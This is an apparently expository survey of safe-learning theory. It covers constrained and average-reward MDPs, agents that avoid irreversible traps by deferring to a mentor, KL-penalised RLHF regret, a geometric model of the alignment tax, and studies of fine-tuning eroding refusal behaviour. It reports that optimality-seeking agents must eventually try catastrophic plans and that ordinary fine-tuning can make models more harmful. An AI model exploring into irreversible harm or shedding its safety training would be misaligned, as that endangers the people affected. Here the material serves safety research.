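Some systems, such as power plants, have no last step, so their owners care about the average reward per step. Wei, Li and Yang (2025) found in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* that the bound for relaxed feasibility again has the same form as for the unconstrained problem. Strict feasibility multiplies this bound by 1/ζ², with no factor of H².

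The improvement comes mostly from a difference in units, because ζ here is the margin per step. A margin of 1 over 10 steps is 0.1 per step, and 1/0.1² is 100, the same factor as in the table. Instead of the number of steps, the bound depends on how much the starting state affects later rewards and how long the system takes to settle.

The evidence is slightly weaker than in the episodic setting because the upper bound relies on an assumption about how much future rewards vary, and the lower bound that fully matches it covers only learners that sample every action in every state equally often.

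Mixtures also become harder to defend. Wei and colleagues let the user draw one policy at random at the start and follow it forever. In a problem like the one with two options, half the users would stay above the limit permanently and half below it. The expected cost meets the limit exactly, but someone living next to a plant that drew the policy above the limit would have no later draw to offset it.

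### Several limits at once

Real systems usually have more than one limit. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends Vaswani and colleagues' method to d limits. Its bound on the data needed grows in proportion to d for relaxed feasibility and to d³ for strict feasibility. With five limits, the bound is 5 times as large as with one limit in the relaxed case and 125 times as large in the strict case.

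These are upper bounds, and the second is probably too high. Buckley and colleagues quote an older bound by Bai and colleagues that grows only in proportion to d, but has H⁶ in place of H⁵. For five limits and H = 10, dH⁶ is 5 million and d³H⁵ is 12.5 million, so the older bound is lower if both measure the margin in the same way. The switching argument also suggests that d³ is more than necessary. If a single policy stays below every limit by at least ζ, switching to it now and then tightens all the limits together, and loses the same amount of reward as tightening one limit.

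Additional limits can also make learning harder by shrinking the margin. Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The first is 1 below the energy limit but 0.8 above the noise limit, and the second is 1 below the noise limit but 0.8 above the energy limit. For either limit alone, ζ is 1. To meet both, the robot has to alternate between the routes, and the largest margin it can keep on both limits is 0.1. With H = 10, the worst-case factor for strict feasibility rises from 100 to 10,000. If each route were still 1 below one limit but more than 1 above the other, no policy could meet both limits, however much data the learner had.

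## Learning where some mistakes cannot be undone

Most regret guarantees assume that a learner can recover from any mistake. A bandit player who pulls a bad arm loses one round's reward and can choose from the same arms in the next round. The assumption fails for a program that flies a spacecraft or performs surgery, where one mistake can ruin everything afterwards.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two states. The learner earns 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a second state, where it earns nothing forever. Kosoy calls such a state a trap. In a second environment, a and b swap roles. The learner can't tell the environments apart until it acts, and a wrong first action puts it in the trap. If it takes a first with probability p, then over T steps it loses about (1 − p)T on average in the first environment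 and at least about pT in the second. One of these is at least T/2, so worst-case regret grows in proportion to T.

Theorists have avoided the problem of irreversible mistakes in three ways. Some assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide learning into episodes and put the learner back at the start after each one. A third group compares the learner only with the best it could do from its current state, so a learner in a trap counts as doing perfectly.

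Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, use a general form of the no-trap assumption, which they call recoverability. Suppose a learner follows the worst possible policy for a while and then switches to the best one. Recoverability means that the later it switches, the closer its prospects are to those of a learner that followed the best policy all along. Under this assumption and mild conditions on discounting, they prove that a version of Thompson sampling has sublinear regret, meaning the average loss per step shrinks to zero.

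Kosoy points out that algorithms with guarantees for broad classes of environments keep exploring, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is harmless in a simulator, but a simulator may leave out details that matter in the physical world.

### Why a good average is not enough

Suppose a system has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe at each step. It looks safe on average, but its chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a catastrophe is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005 percent. To raise that chance to 99 percent, the average risk would have to fall to about one in a million per step.

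Sublinear regret doesn't solve this, because it only requires the average risk to tend to zero, whereas avoiding irreparable mistakes requires the total risk to be small. Suppose that as the system learns, its risk of catastrophe at step t falls to 0.1/√t. The average risk tends to zero and is only 0.2 percent over the first 10,000 steps, but the risks over those steps add up to about 20, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about two in a billion.

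### An agent that must try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that asymptotic optimality, a much weaker goal than low regret, still leads to disaster in a dangerous world. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current situation, regardless of earlier losses. The strong version requires this with probability 1 in every environment of a given class, and the weak version requires it only on average over time.

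Their class contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including environments that never reset and ones whose rules change. In one environment, for example, the agent earns a reward only by correctly labeling the current step number "prime" or "composite".

The theorem also depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, which is that no course of action in the true environment makes the agent's value approach 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and value is expected discounted future reward, scaled to the same range. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't do so nearly all the time.

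Take a robot that keeps passing the top of a cliff. The proof that it must drive over the edge has four steps:

1. Suppose the robot is asymptotically optimal in the strong sense but never drives over the edge.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical except that driving over the edge brings the maximum reward forever. A computer could simulate this world if it could simulate the first, so it belongs to the class.
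3. The robot never drives over the edge, so its experience is the same in both worlds, and so is its behaviour.
4. In the second world, the best available value is 1 every time the robot passes the cliff. By the No Heaven assumption, the robot's own value stays below 1, so the gap never closes. The robot is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second world, which contradicts the first step.

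If the robot survives its first fall, the same argument applies to a world that rewards only the second fall, and so on. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument from single actions to longer plans. In any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, the agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely many times. If one of those plans has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 0.004 percent, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

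The general theorem covers any event, so it needs no definition of destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with some fixed probability. For weakly optimal agents the conclusion is slightly weaker, because the opportunities may continue as long as they become rare. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can no longer destroy itself as incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world could normally do so. That word is too strong for some cases, such as when somebody has fenced off the cliff.

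Safety and guaranteed optimality therefore conflict outright in this setting. More experience doesn't help, since it only brings more attempts. A learner confined to a safe set that it can't expand stays safe but never finds the best action.

The conflict depends on the guarantee covering even worlds that punish the first 999 jumps off a cliff and reward the thousandth. Few designers would insist on a guarantee that broad. The theorem also gives no timescale, so an agent might run for a very long time before it tries anything fatal.

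### Giving up the guarantee

One alternative is for the agent to maximise expected reward according to its beliefs. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is an even chance that this step will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for always taking the first. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103. Trying it again then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring.

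If the second action starts giving reward at step 200, the agent will never find out, even though its behavior seems sensible. Its safety also depends entirely on its initial beliefs. Leike and colleagues note that very bad initial beliefs can keep such an agent on an arbitrarily bad policy, provided the policy earns some reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different weakening, in which the agent aims to do at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself but sometimes lets the mentor choose the action, more often when it expects to learn more from watching. Because it starts with a finite amount to learn, the probability of deferring falls to zero. Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

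In an experiment on a ten-by-ten grid, many squares contained a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Mentee's mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor in about 7 percent of steps. It has no overall guarantee of safety, because it can still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it wrongly believes that an action is safe.

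### Payoffs that multiply

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied whether a mentor can make such a guarantee possible. At each step the agent sees an input, such as a patient's scan, and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the right action for that input. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's.

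The goal is for both the agent's total regret and the share of steps in which it asks for help to approach zero as the planned number of steps, T, grows. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

The agent relies on an assumption called local generalization to learn about inputs it hasn't asked about. Under this assumption, using the mentor's action for input x′ on input x, instead of the right action for x, changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

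Even with this assumption, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. To show this, Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk, while the other's risk is zero at the section's edges and highest in the middle. The agent can't infer from one section which action is safe in another.

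Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and L is 1. The wrong action has an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 times can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it chooses wrongly about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11), or roughly 0.001 percent, while the mentor's is 100 percent.

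The adversary needs many more sections than the agent has questions, so that the agent makes most of its guesses without information. But the adversary also needs far fewer sections than steps, because narrow sections limit how dangerous a wrong action can be.

### When asking for help is enough

The impossibility result relies on a mentor whose policy could be almost anything. Plaut and colleagues get the opposite result when the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is learnable in the usual sense.

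The VC dimension is one measure of learnability. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class has a policy for every possible combination of two actions. Policies that brake whenever an obstacle is nearer than some threshold have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them brakes for a distant obstacle but not for a nearer one. In the example with sections, the VC dimension is the number of sections, which grows without limit. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. For completely adversarial inputs, Plaut and colleagues require a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that limits how many mistakes a learner would make if it saw the right answer after every step.

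The algorithm combines two methods. The first is Hedge, a standard algorithm that gives each candidate policy a weight. At random steps, the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. At other steps, it draws a policy, favouring those with high weights, and considers the action that policy recommends.

Before acting, the agent checks whether the mentor has taken that action for a similar input. If the nearest example is too far away, it asks the mentor. This check limits how dangerous each mistake can be, while Hedge limits the number of mistakes.

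With a single input feature and a million steps, the theory allows about 100 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each adds a risk of at most about 0.01 percent, so the total is at most about 1 percent. The agent asks for help about 100,000 times, mostly at random steps. The designer sets a stricter similarity threshold for longer planned runs, so total regret can fall even though the agent acts more often.

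In these settings, catastrophic risk no longer makes learning impossible. The learner does need some of the mentor's time, but it asks for help less often as the run gets longer.

### Actions with lasting effects

In the 2024 model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, and regret compares its actions with the mentor's on the same inputs. A real-world agent also has to accomplish something, and its actions affect which situations it faces later.

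Kosoy had already analysed a small version of this problem. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability, but it is allowed to perform badly in other ways.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. At regular intervals it draws one according to its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It takes an action itself only if the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis still on the list, and otherwise it delegates to the advisor. It drops hypotheses that become sufficiently unlikely.

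If rewards matter for about H steps ahead, regret is of order H^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order H^(1/4). With H at a million, regret is about 32,000 and there are about 32 delegations, ignoring constants and a factor that grows with the number of hypotheses.

The agent approaches the best possible performance without trying everything. This doesn't contradict Cohen and colleagues' theorem, because Kosoy's assumptions rule out the worlds used in its proof. Under those assumptions, if the advisor never drives off the cliff, the agent can infer that driving off it wouldn't lead to a reward worth having.

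Kosoy's analysis assumes finitely many states, but a robot may never see exactly the same scene twice. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) allows infinitely many states and irreversible actions, without resets. It measures regret as the difference between the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point and what the agent earns. If the agent enters a trap that the mentor would have avoided, its regret includes everything it loses afterwards.

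They proved that an algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. If the total chance that the agent's mistakes take it off the mentor's course is R, its expected loss over T steps is at most roughly RT, because the agent loses at most 1 per step after going off course. When R shrinks to zero as T grows, the average loss per step does too. This result applies to any algorithm whose guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalization.

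Both regret and the number of questions are at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) when n numbers describe each state. The table shows the resulting bound on the share of steps in which the agent asks for help, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a state | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
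| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10^22 |

A camera image contains millions of numbers, so the guarantee is of little practical use unless a few of them capture everything relevant. But these are upper bounds for an agent that starts with no data, and Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial dataset could reduce them considerably.

### A mentor worth copying

In both papers, Plaut and colleagues measure the agent's safety against the mentor's. A mentor with a 0.1 percent risk of failure per step would almost never get through 10,000 steps, so an agent that is certain to fail would have a regret of only 0.00005. In the 2024 paper, they respond that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one. Kosoy's advisor can be unskilled but must never enter a trap, which is hard for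 a person to ensure in an unfamiliar situation.

Having the mentor instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions would interrupt the agent less, but Cohen and colleagues argue that this can fail in complex environments. People avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think of them, and they may not recognise the danger when an agent proposes one.

### Situations that only look alike

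Local generalization fails if a small change in the input makes a familiar action much more dangerous. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared spots by size alone would wrongly treat them as similar. A better description of the input would put them far apart, and the agent needs only the distances, not the description itself. But the distances must be exactly right, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one.

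The assumption can't simply be dropped. If any departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this in general while asking the mentor questions at a falling rate, even when the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are well spread.

### No time to ask

All these algorithms assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. A driver who has stopped paying attention can't answer in half a second, and a company with a million deployed systems may not be able to supply a mentor for each.

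*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. Doing nothing always gives a reward of 0 and teaches the agent nothing. Acting gives a reward of at most 1, with no limit on how negative it can be. The agent knows that acting is beneficial for one typical input and that the reward changes at a limited rate as inputs become less typical.

The algorithm acts only on inputs within a certain distance of the typical one, and stops acting in any part of that region where the evidence shows that acting is harmful. If inputs come from a fixed distribution, regret is sublinear. Part of the regret comes from benefits the agent forgoes on unusual inputs. If 1 percent of a million inputs are too unusual to risk acting on, the agent can miss the benefit of acting on up to 10,000 inputs.

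Caution fails when every input is unusual. Suppose the agent faces 1,000 inputs and doesn't know whether acting will earn 1 each time or lose 999 each time. It might lose 999 if it acts even once, but it might forgo 1,000 if it never acts. Liaw and Plaut proved that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in such cases.

Their model also doesn't include permanent traps. Any single loss is finite, so a long enough run can make up for it, and the algorithm accepts some moderate losses to learn. The algorithm also requires that doing nothing be safe, much as a learner under a baseline constraint relies on known defaults for protection. A program that recommends treatments can decline to make a recommendation, but a surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation.

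## What theory says about the cost of aligning a language model

The agents in the last section stayed safe by keeping close to a mentor's choices. Developers of language models also keep the model they are training close to a trusted policy, but they penalize deviations instead of forbidding them.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answers people prefer. In bandit terms, the prompt is the context, the answer is the action, and the reward is a score for how much people like the answer. Training on reward alone can damage abilities the model already had, so developers usually subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically the same model before this stage of training.

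### Why the penalised problem is quick to learn

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study the objective

J(π) = average reward of π − KL(π, reference)/η.

A small η means a strong penalty. The best policy multiplies the reference's probability of each answer by e^(η × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the reference gives two answers equally often, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The best policy then gives the better answer 73 percent of the time when η = 1 and 99.3 percent of the time when η = 5.

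The paper's algorithm, KL-UCB, estimates the reward of each answer and adds a bonus where it has little data. It then draws an answer from the policy that would be best if those optimistic estimates were true. Zhao and colleagues proved that its regret over T rounds is of order η log T, multiplied by terms that depend on how complicated the reward function may be. Earlier analyses had given regret of order √T, the same as for ordinary bandits.

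The improvement comes because the penalty makes the objective nearly flat around its best point. Suppose the learner overrates an answer by e. Without the penalty, it may give that answer every time and lose up to e. With the penalty, the error shifts the probabilities by only about ηe, which lowers the objective by about ηe². After t rounds, e is about 1/√t, so the loss in that round is about 1/√t without the penalty and η/t with it. Over T rounds, these losses add up to about √T and η log T. For a million rounds and η = 10, the totals are 1,000 without the penalty and 138 with it, ignoring constants.

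*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is close to the best possible. With K arms and T rounds, the regret of KL-UCB is at most of order ηK log² T, and no algorithm can guarantee less than order ηK log T. Once η exceeds √(T/K), the penalty is too weak to help, and the regret returns to order √(KT). With 10 arms and a million rounds, that threshold is about 316.

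### The reward that the penalty gives up

Zhao and colleagues present their theorem as evidence that penalised learning is more efficient, but penalised regret and ordinary regret use different benchmarks. Penalised regret compares the learner with the best penalised policy, which earns less reward than the best unpenalised one. In the example with η = 1, the best penalised policy gives the worse answer 27 percent of the time. A learner that copied it from the first round would have no penalised regret, yet over a million rounds it would earn about 269,000 less reward than a learner that always gave the better answer. Ji and colleagues warn in a remark that an algorithm with logarithmic penalised regret may not do well on ordinary regret.

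The best penalised policy falls short of the maximum average reward by at most log(1/p)/η per round, where p is the reference's probability of giving the best answer. A policy that always gave the best answer would incur a penalty of log(1/p)/η, and the best penalised policy has at least as high a reward after subtracting the penalty. The shortfall can be of order 1/η. For example, if the reference is equally likely to give either of two answers whose rewards differ by 1.28/η, the best penalised policy loses 0.28/η per round.

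Ordinary regret is therefore at most the penalised regret plus a term of order T/η. The table shows their sum for a million rounds, ignoring constants and the number of arms.

| η | Learning term, η log T | Reward given up, T/η | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 138 | 100,000 | 100,138 |
| 100 | 1,382 | 10,000 | 11,382 |
| 269 | 3,717 | 3,717 | 7,434 |

The best choice is η = √(T/log T), which gives a total of 2√(T log T), the √T rate again with an extra logarithmic factor. A better analysis couldn't lower this total much, because the worst-case lower bound of order √(KT) applies to every algorithm, including those that use a KL penalty while learning.

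Sample complexity follows the same pattern. Getting within ε of the best penalised score takes about η/ε observations, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary reward. But a developer who uses the penalised score to get within ε of the best ordinary reward needs an η of about 1/ε, which brings the number of observations back to about 1/ε².

The penalty reduces reward much less when one answer is clearly better. With two equally likely answers whose rewards differ by 0.5 and an η of 20, the best penalised policy loses only about 23 units of reward over a million rounds. But ordinary algorithms also have logarithmic regret on a fixed problem like this, so the penalty still has no advantage.

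Zhao and colleagues connect their theorem to how little data developers have needed in practice. They point out that Anthropic's Claude, with 52 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, improved substantially with tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps. The theorem may be part of the reason, but it probably matters more that a pretrained model already gives good answers fairly often. For a model that finds the best answer one time in ten, log(1/p) is 2.3, compared with 13.8 for a model that finds it one time in a million.

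The logarithmic rate really does let developers learn what they want from less data if they want the model to stay near the reference for its own sake. For instance, they may trust the reference's general abilities more than the reward score, so that the penalised objective is closer to the intended one than reward alone. The reward given up is then not a loss.

### Learning without deliberate exploration

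The penalty also reduces computation. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best penalised policy gives each answer with between e^(−η) and e^η times the reference's probability. The policy therefore keeps giving every answer that the reference sometimes gives, so the learner can skip the exploration bonus, which often takes a lot of computation, and act on its current estimates. The paper proves that this greedy method also has regret of order log T, even when it learns only from comparisons.

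Greedy sampling saves computation, but its bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with η. In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) give a bound of order ηe^(2η) log T, multiplied by a logarithmic term for the number of candidate reward functions. Their proof relies on the probabilities of any answer under any two policies the learner might follow differing by a factor of at most e^(2η), which makes data from every earlier round relevant to the current one. The bound for KL-UCB has no exponential factor, but it grows with the eluder dimension, a measure of how often new cases can differ from what a learner predicts. For a million rounds and η = 1, the greedy bound is lower once the eluder dimension exceeds about 100. For η = 3, the threshold is about 5,600.

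At η = 269, where the total in the table is smallest, e^(2η) has more than 230 digits, so the greedy guarantee is too loose to be useful. Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in simulations, running both methods for 5,000 rounds on a problem with three contexts and three actions and varying η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret when η was small or moderate, but KL-UCB did better when η was large. So exploration is nearly free only while the penalty is strong, which is also when the penalty reduces reward the most.

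### A geometric definition of the tax

None of this says which abilities a model loses when developers make it safer. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, addresses that question by treating the KL penalty as a budget for how far alignment may move a model's internal state. (The paper also goes by the title *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*)

Each layer of a language model turns text into a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. Young assumes that the model becomes safer as this point moves in a particular direction, represented by an arrow v of length 1. Each capability, such as arithmetic, has its own arrow of length 1, pointing in the direction that improves it fastest. The capability subspace consists of all combinations of these capability arrows. Alignment training moves the point by δ, a change of length at most B. The safety gain is the component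 of δ along v, and the change in each capability is the component of δ along that capability's arrow.

Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of v's projection onto the capability subspace. With a single capability at an angle α to v, τ is cos² α, which is 0 when the two directions are at right angles and 1 when they lie on the same line.

The best achievable safety gain follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose the developer wants capability to change by exactly C. That uses up a length C of the budget along the capability arrow and leaves √(B² − C²) to spend at right angles to it. The safety arrow has a component cos α along the capability arrow and sin α at right angles, so the largest safety gain is

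S = C cos α + sin α √(B² − C²).

When C is zero, capability does not change and the available safety gain is B sin α, which equals B√(1 − τ). The formula B√(1 − τ) also holds with many capabilities. Without changing any capability, a developer can get 87 percent of the maximum safety gain at a tax rate of 0.25, and still 32 percent at a rate of 0.9.

### Which way the arrows point

Because τ is a square, it has the same value whether safety and capability reinforce or oppose each other. The table shows the frontier for a budget of 1.

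| Angle between the arrows | τ | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Capability change at maximum safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −1 |

When α is either 60° or 120°, the tax rate is 0.25 and the safety gain with capability unchanged is 0.87. But pursuing safety as far as possible raises capability by 0.5 at 60° and lowers it by 0.5 at 120°. A rule that capability must not fall therefore has no effect at 60°, where the developer can get the full safety gain of 1, while at 120° it limits the gain to 0.87. The tax rate measures how strongly safety and capability are coupled, but a developer also needs the sign of cos α to know whether they conflict.

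Young's equations handle the sign correctly. One corollary covers a "negative tax", where a capability improvement that points partly towards safety adds to the safety gain. Young's commentary does not always get the sign right, even in the version of 3 March 2026. Young calls the trade-off at 0° "linear and unavoidable", although the formula there reduces to S = C, so safety and capability rise together. Young explains τ = 1 as "any safety gain requires capability loss", which for a single capability is true at 180° but false at 0°. Young also describes an "entangled regime" near 0° as the hard problem, in which safety gains reduce capability almost one for one, but that description fits angles near 180°.

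Squaring also makes the effect on capability look smaller than it is. At maximum safety, capability rises or falls by B√τ, so a tax rate of 1 percent means a change equal to 10 percent of the budget. When τ is small, preventing that change sacrifices little safety. At τ = 0.01, holding capability fixed gives up only 0.5 percent of the safety gain. This is encouraging for methods that train for safety while protecting capabilities, provided developers use them.

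*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) avoids the sign problem by defining the tax as the capability lost when a model reaches a fixed safety target, such as a maximum rate of rule violations. In Young's geometry with a budget of 1, a model at 120° can reach a target of 0.8 and still gain 0.12 in capability, so there is no tax. Reaching 0.9 at the same angle lowers capability by 0.07, while at 60° the model can reach 0.9 and gain 0.83. Under this definition, the tax also depends on how much safety the developer asks for.

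### Whether larger models pay less

Young also predicts how the tax changes with the number of dimensions, d. Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the arrows for unrelated features can't all be at right angles. Some overlap between safety and capability therefore arises only because there are too few dimensions, and some comes from the tasks themselves. For example, Young notes that persuasive writing uses the same skills as manipulation, such as modelling what a reader believes.

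If the arrows for unrelated capabilities point in random directions, each adds 1/d to the tax rate on average. With m such capabilities,

τ ≈ τ₀ + m/d,

where τ₀ is the sum of the squared overlaps that come from the tasks. Suppose one capability has a built-in overlap of 0.3 with safety and 100 others are unrelated to it. With 1,000 dimensions, the tax rate is about 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19. With 10,000 dimensions, it falls to 0.10, and it can never go below 0.09. If larger models also acquire capabilities in proportion to their dimensions, m/d stays constant and scaling doesn't help at all.

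A random arrow is as likely to point towards safety as away from it, so accidental overlaps help about as many capabilities as they hurt. The typical effect on each capability shrinks only as 1/√d, so ten times as many dimensions reduce it by a factor of about three. τ₀ is a permanent source of conflict only for capabilities whose built-in overlap with safety is negative, and it is a permanent benefit for the others.

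### Two safety goals at once

Developers usually want alignment to achieve several goals, such as harmlessness and helpfulness. Young argues that requiring a capability to stay fixed can "strictly" improve the trade-off between two such goals if pursuing one raises the capability and pursuing the other lowers it. This seems to contradict the fact that a constraint can't raise the best achievable score.

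The apparent contradiction comes from a difference in units. Suppose two safety arrows are at right angles, and a capability arrow has an overlap of 0.6 with the first and −0.6 with the second. With a budget of 1 and no constraint, the largest equal gain for the two safety goals is 0.71. When capability must stay fixed, Young's formula gives an equal gain of 0.88, but it measures each gain as a share of the most that goal could gain under the constraint. The constraint lowers that maximum from 1 to 0.8, so the gain in the original units is 0.8 × 0.88, or 0.71 again. The constraint does not reduce the equal gain here because the best compromise already leaves capability unchanged. Fixing capability may still help a training method that would otherwise miss that compromise.

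### Assumptions and tests

Young's results hold for small changes at a single layer, with safety and capability both encoded as straight directions. Under larger changes, those directions may rotate. The results also describe average behaviour, and Young expects the alignment tax to be higher for a model that must withstand deliberate attacks. Each capability's direction is the one that improves it fastest, so the theory needs a starting model that a small change could improve. A model already at its peak for some capability has no such direction, and any change that affects the capability makes it worse.

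Treating safety as one direction is probably too simple. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that ten directions captured 60 to 70 percent of the information about misalignment in models that handle both images and text. Ten is still very few for such a space, which is good for monitoring and repair. Young's definitions allow for several safety directions, although most of the theorems use one. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* describes the alignment tax as spread over the whole network, so a single layer may show only a small part of it.

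Young ran no experiments. The paper shows that several earlier findings fit the theory, including the small benchmark losses of some safety methods, but Young doesn't count them as evidence because any theory with an adjustable degree of conflict would fit them too. The theory also makes two predictions that go beyond these findings. The first is that developers should be able to estimate the tax on each capability from a model's internal state before alignment training begins. The second is that, across a family of models of different sizes, the tax should shrink towards zero for some capabilities and level off for others. The first would be very useful if it worked, since developers now have to train a model and then test it to measure the loss. Anyone testing either prediction should record the sign of each overlap as well as its square.

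### Why later training erodes safety

Alignment may not last, even when it didn't reduce the model's performance. Many companies fine-tune a model that someone else has aligned, meaning they train it further on their own data. This often makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the data are harmless.

Simple geometry suggests that it shouldn't. Safety seems to depend on a small number of directions in the space of a model's parameters. If 100 directions matter in a model with a billion parameters, a random update puts only about one ten-millionth of its squared length into them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain why real training can do far more damage. Their argument has three conditions:

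1. Safety depends on a few directions, and moving along any of them quickly makes it worse.
2. The first fine-tuning steps are almost at right angles to those directions.
3. As training proceeds, the path curves towards them.

After a short training time t, a path has moved straight ahead by a distance proportional to t and drifted sideways by about γt²/2, where γ measures how strongly it curves into the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues assume that the aligned model starts at a peak of safety, so the loss of safety is proportional to the square of the drift and is at least about γ²t⁴/8 early in training. Doubling the training time multiplies this loss by 16, which could make a smooth decline look like a sudden collapse. The sign problem doesn't arise here because safety falls in every direction from a peak.

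The claim that degradation is "structurally inevitable" holds only when all three of the theorem's conditions are met. Springer and colleagues confirmed the first condition in two small models but didn't measure the third, because calculating the curvature requires too much computing power. They also didn't test the fourth-power law directly. They fine-tuned each model on different data, then rated how harmful its answers to 520 dangerous requests were on a scale from 1 to 5.

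| Data used to fine-tune all parameters | Qwen3-1.7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 random maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

The same 100 maths problems damaged one model badly and the other only slightly, so the harm depends on the model as well as the data. Two of Springer and colleagues' results are exceptions to their statement that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. When they trained LLaMA with LoRA, which adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, its harmfulness score was 1.10 after either the summaries or the maths problems, marginally below where it started.

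They also tried to detect the danger by calculating how far each fine-tuning update moved the model in its sensitive directions. For full fine-tuning, this overlap score mostly separated harmful datasets from benign ones, but it missed a set of 100 ordinary-looking instructions that raised both models' harmfulness to about 3.7. It didn't clearly work for LoRA. Calculating the score also requires a finished update, so a developer can use it to check a model before release but not before training.

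If the curving path is the main cause, a developer can't protect safety by steering the first update away from the sensitive directions and then training as usual. The directions and the path both change, so the developer has to keep recalculating them. This takes extra computation in every round of fine-tuning. When anyone can download a model's parameters, the person who has to do that computation is usually not the one who did the original safety training.

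## Measured costs of safety training and safeguards in language models

Researchers usually measure an alignment tax by giving a model the same tests before and after safety training. The difference in scores depends on which abilities they test, which model they start from and how well they train it.

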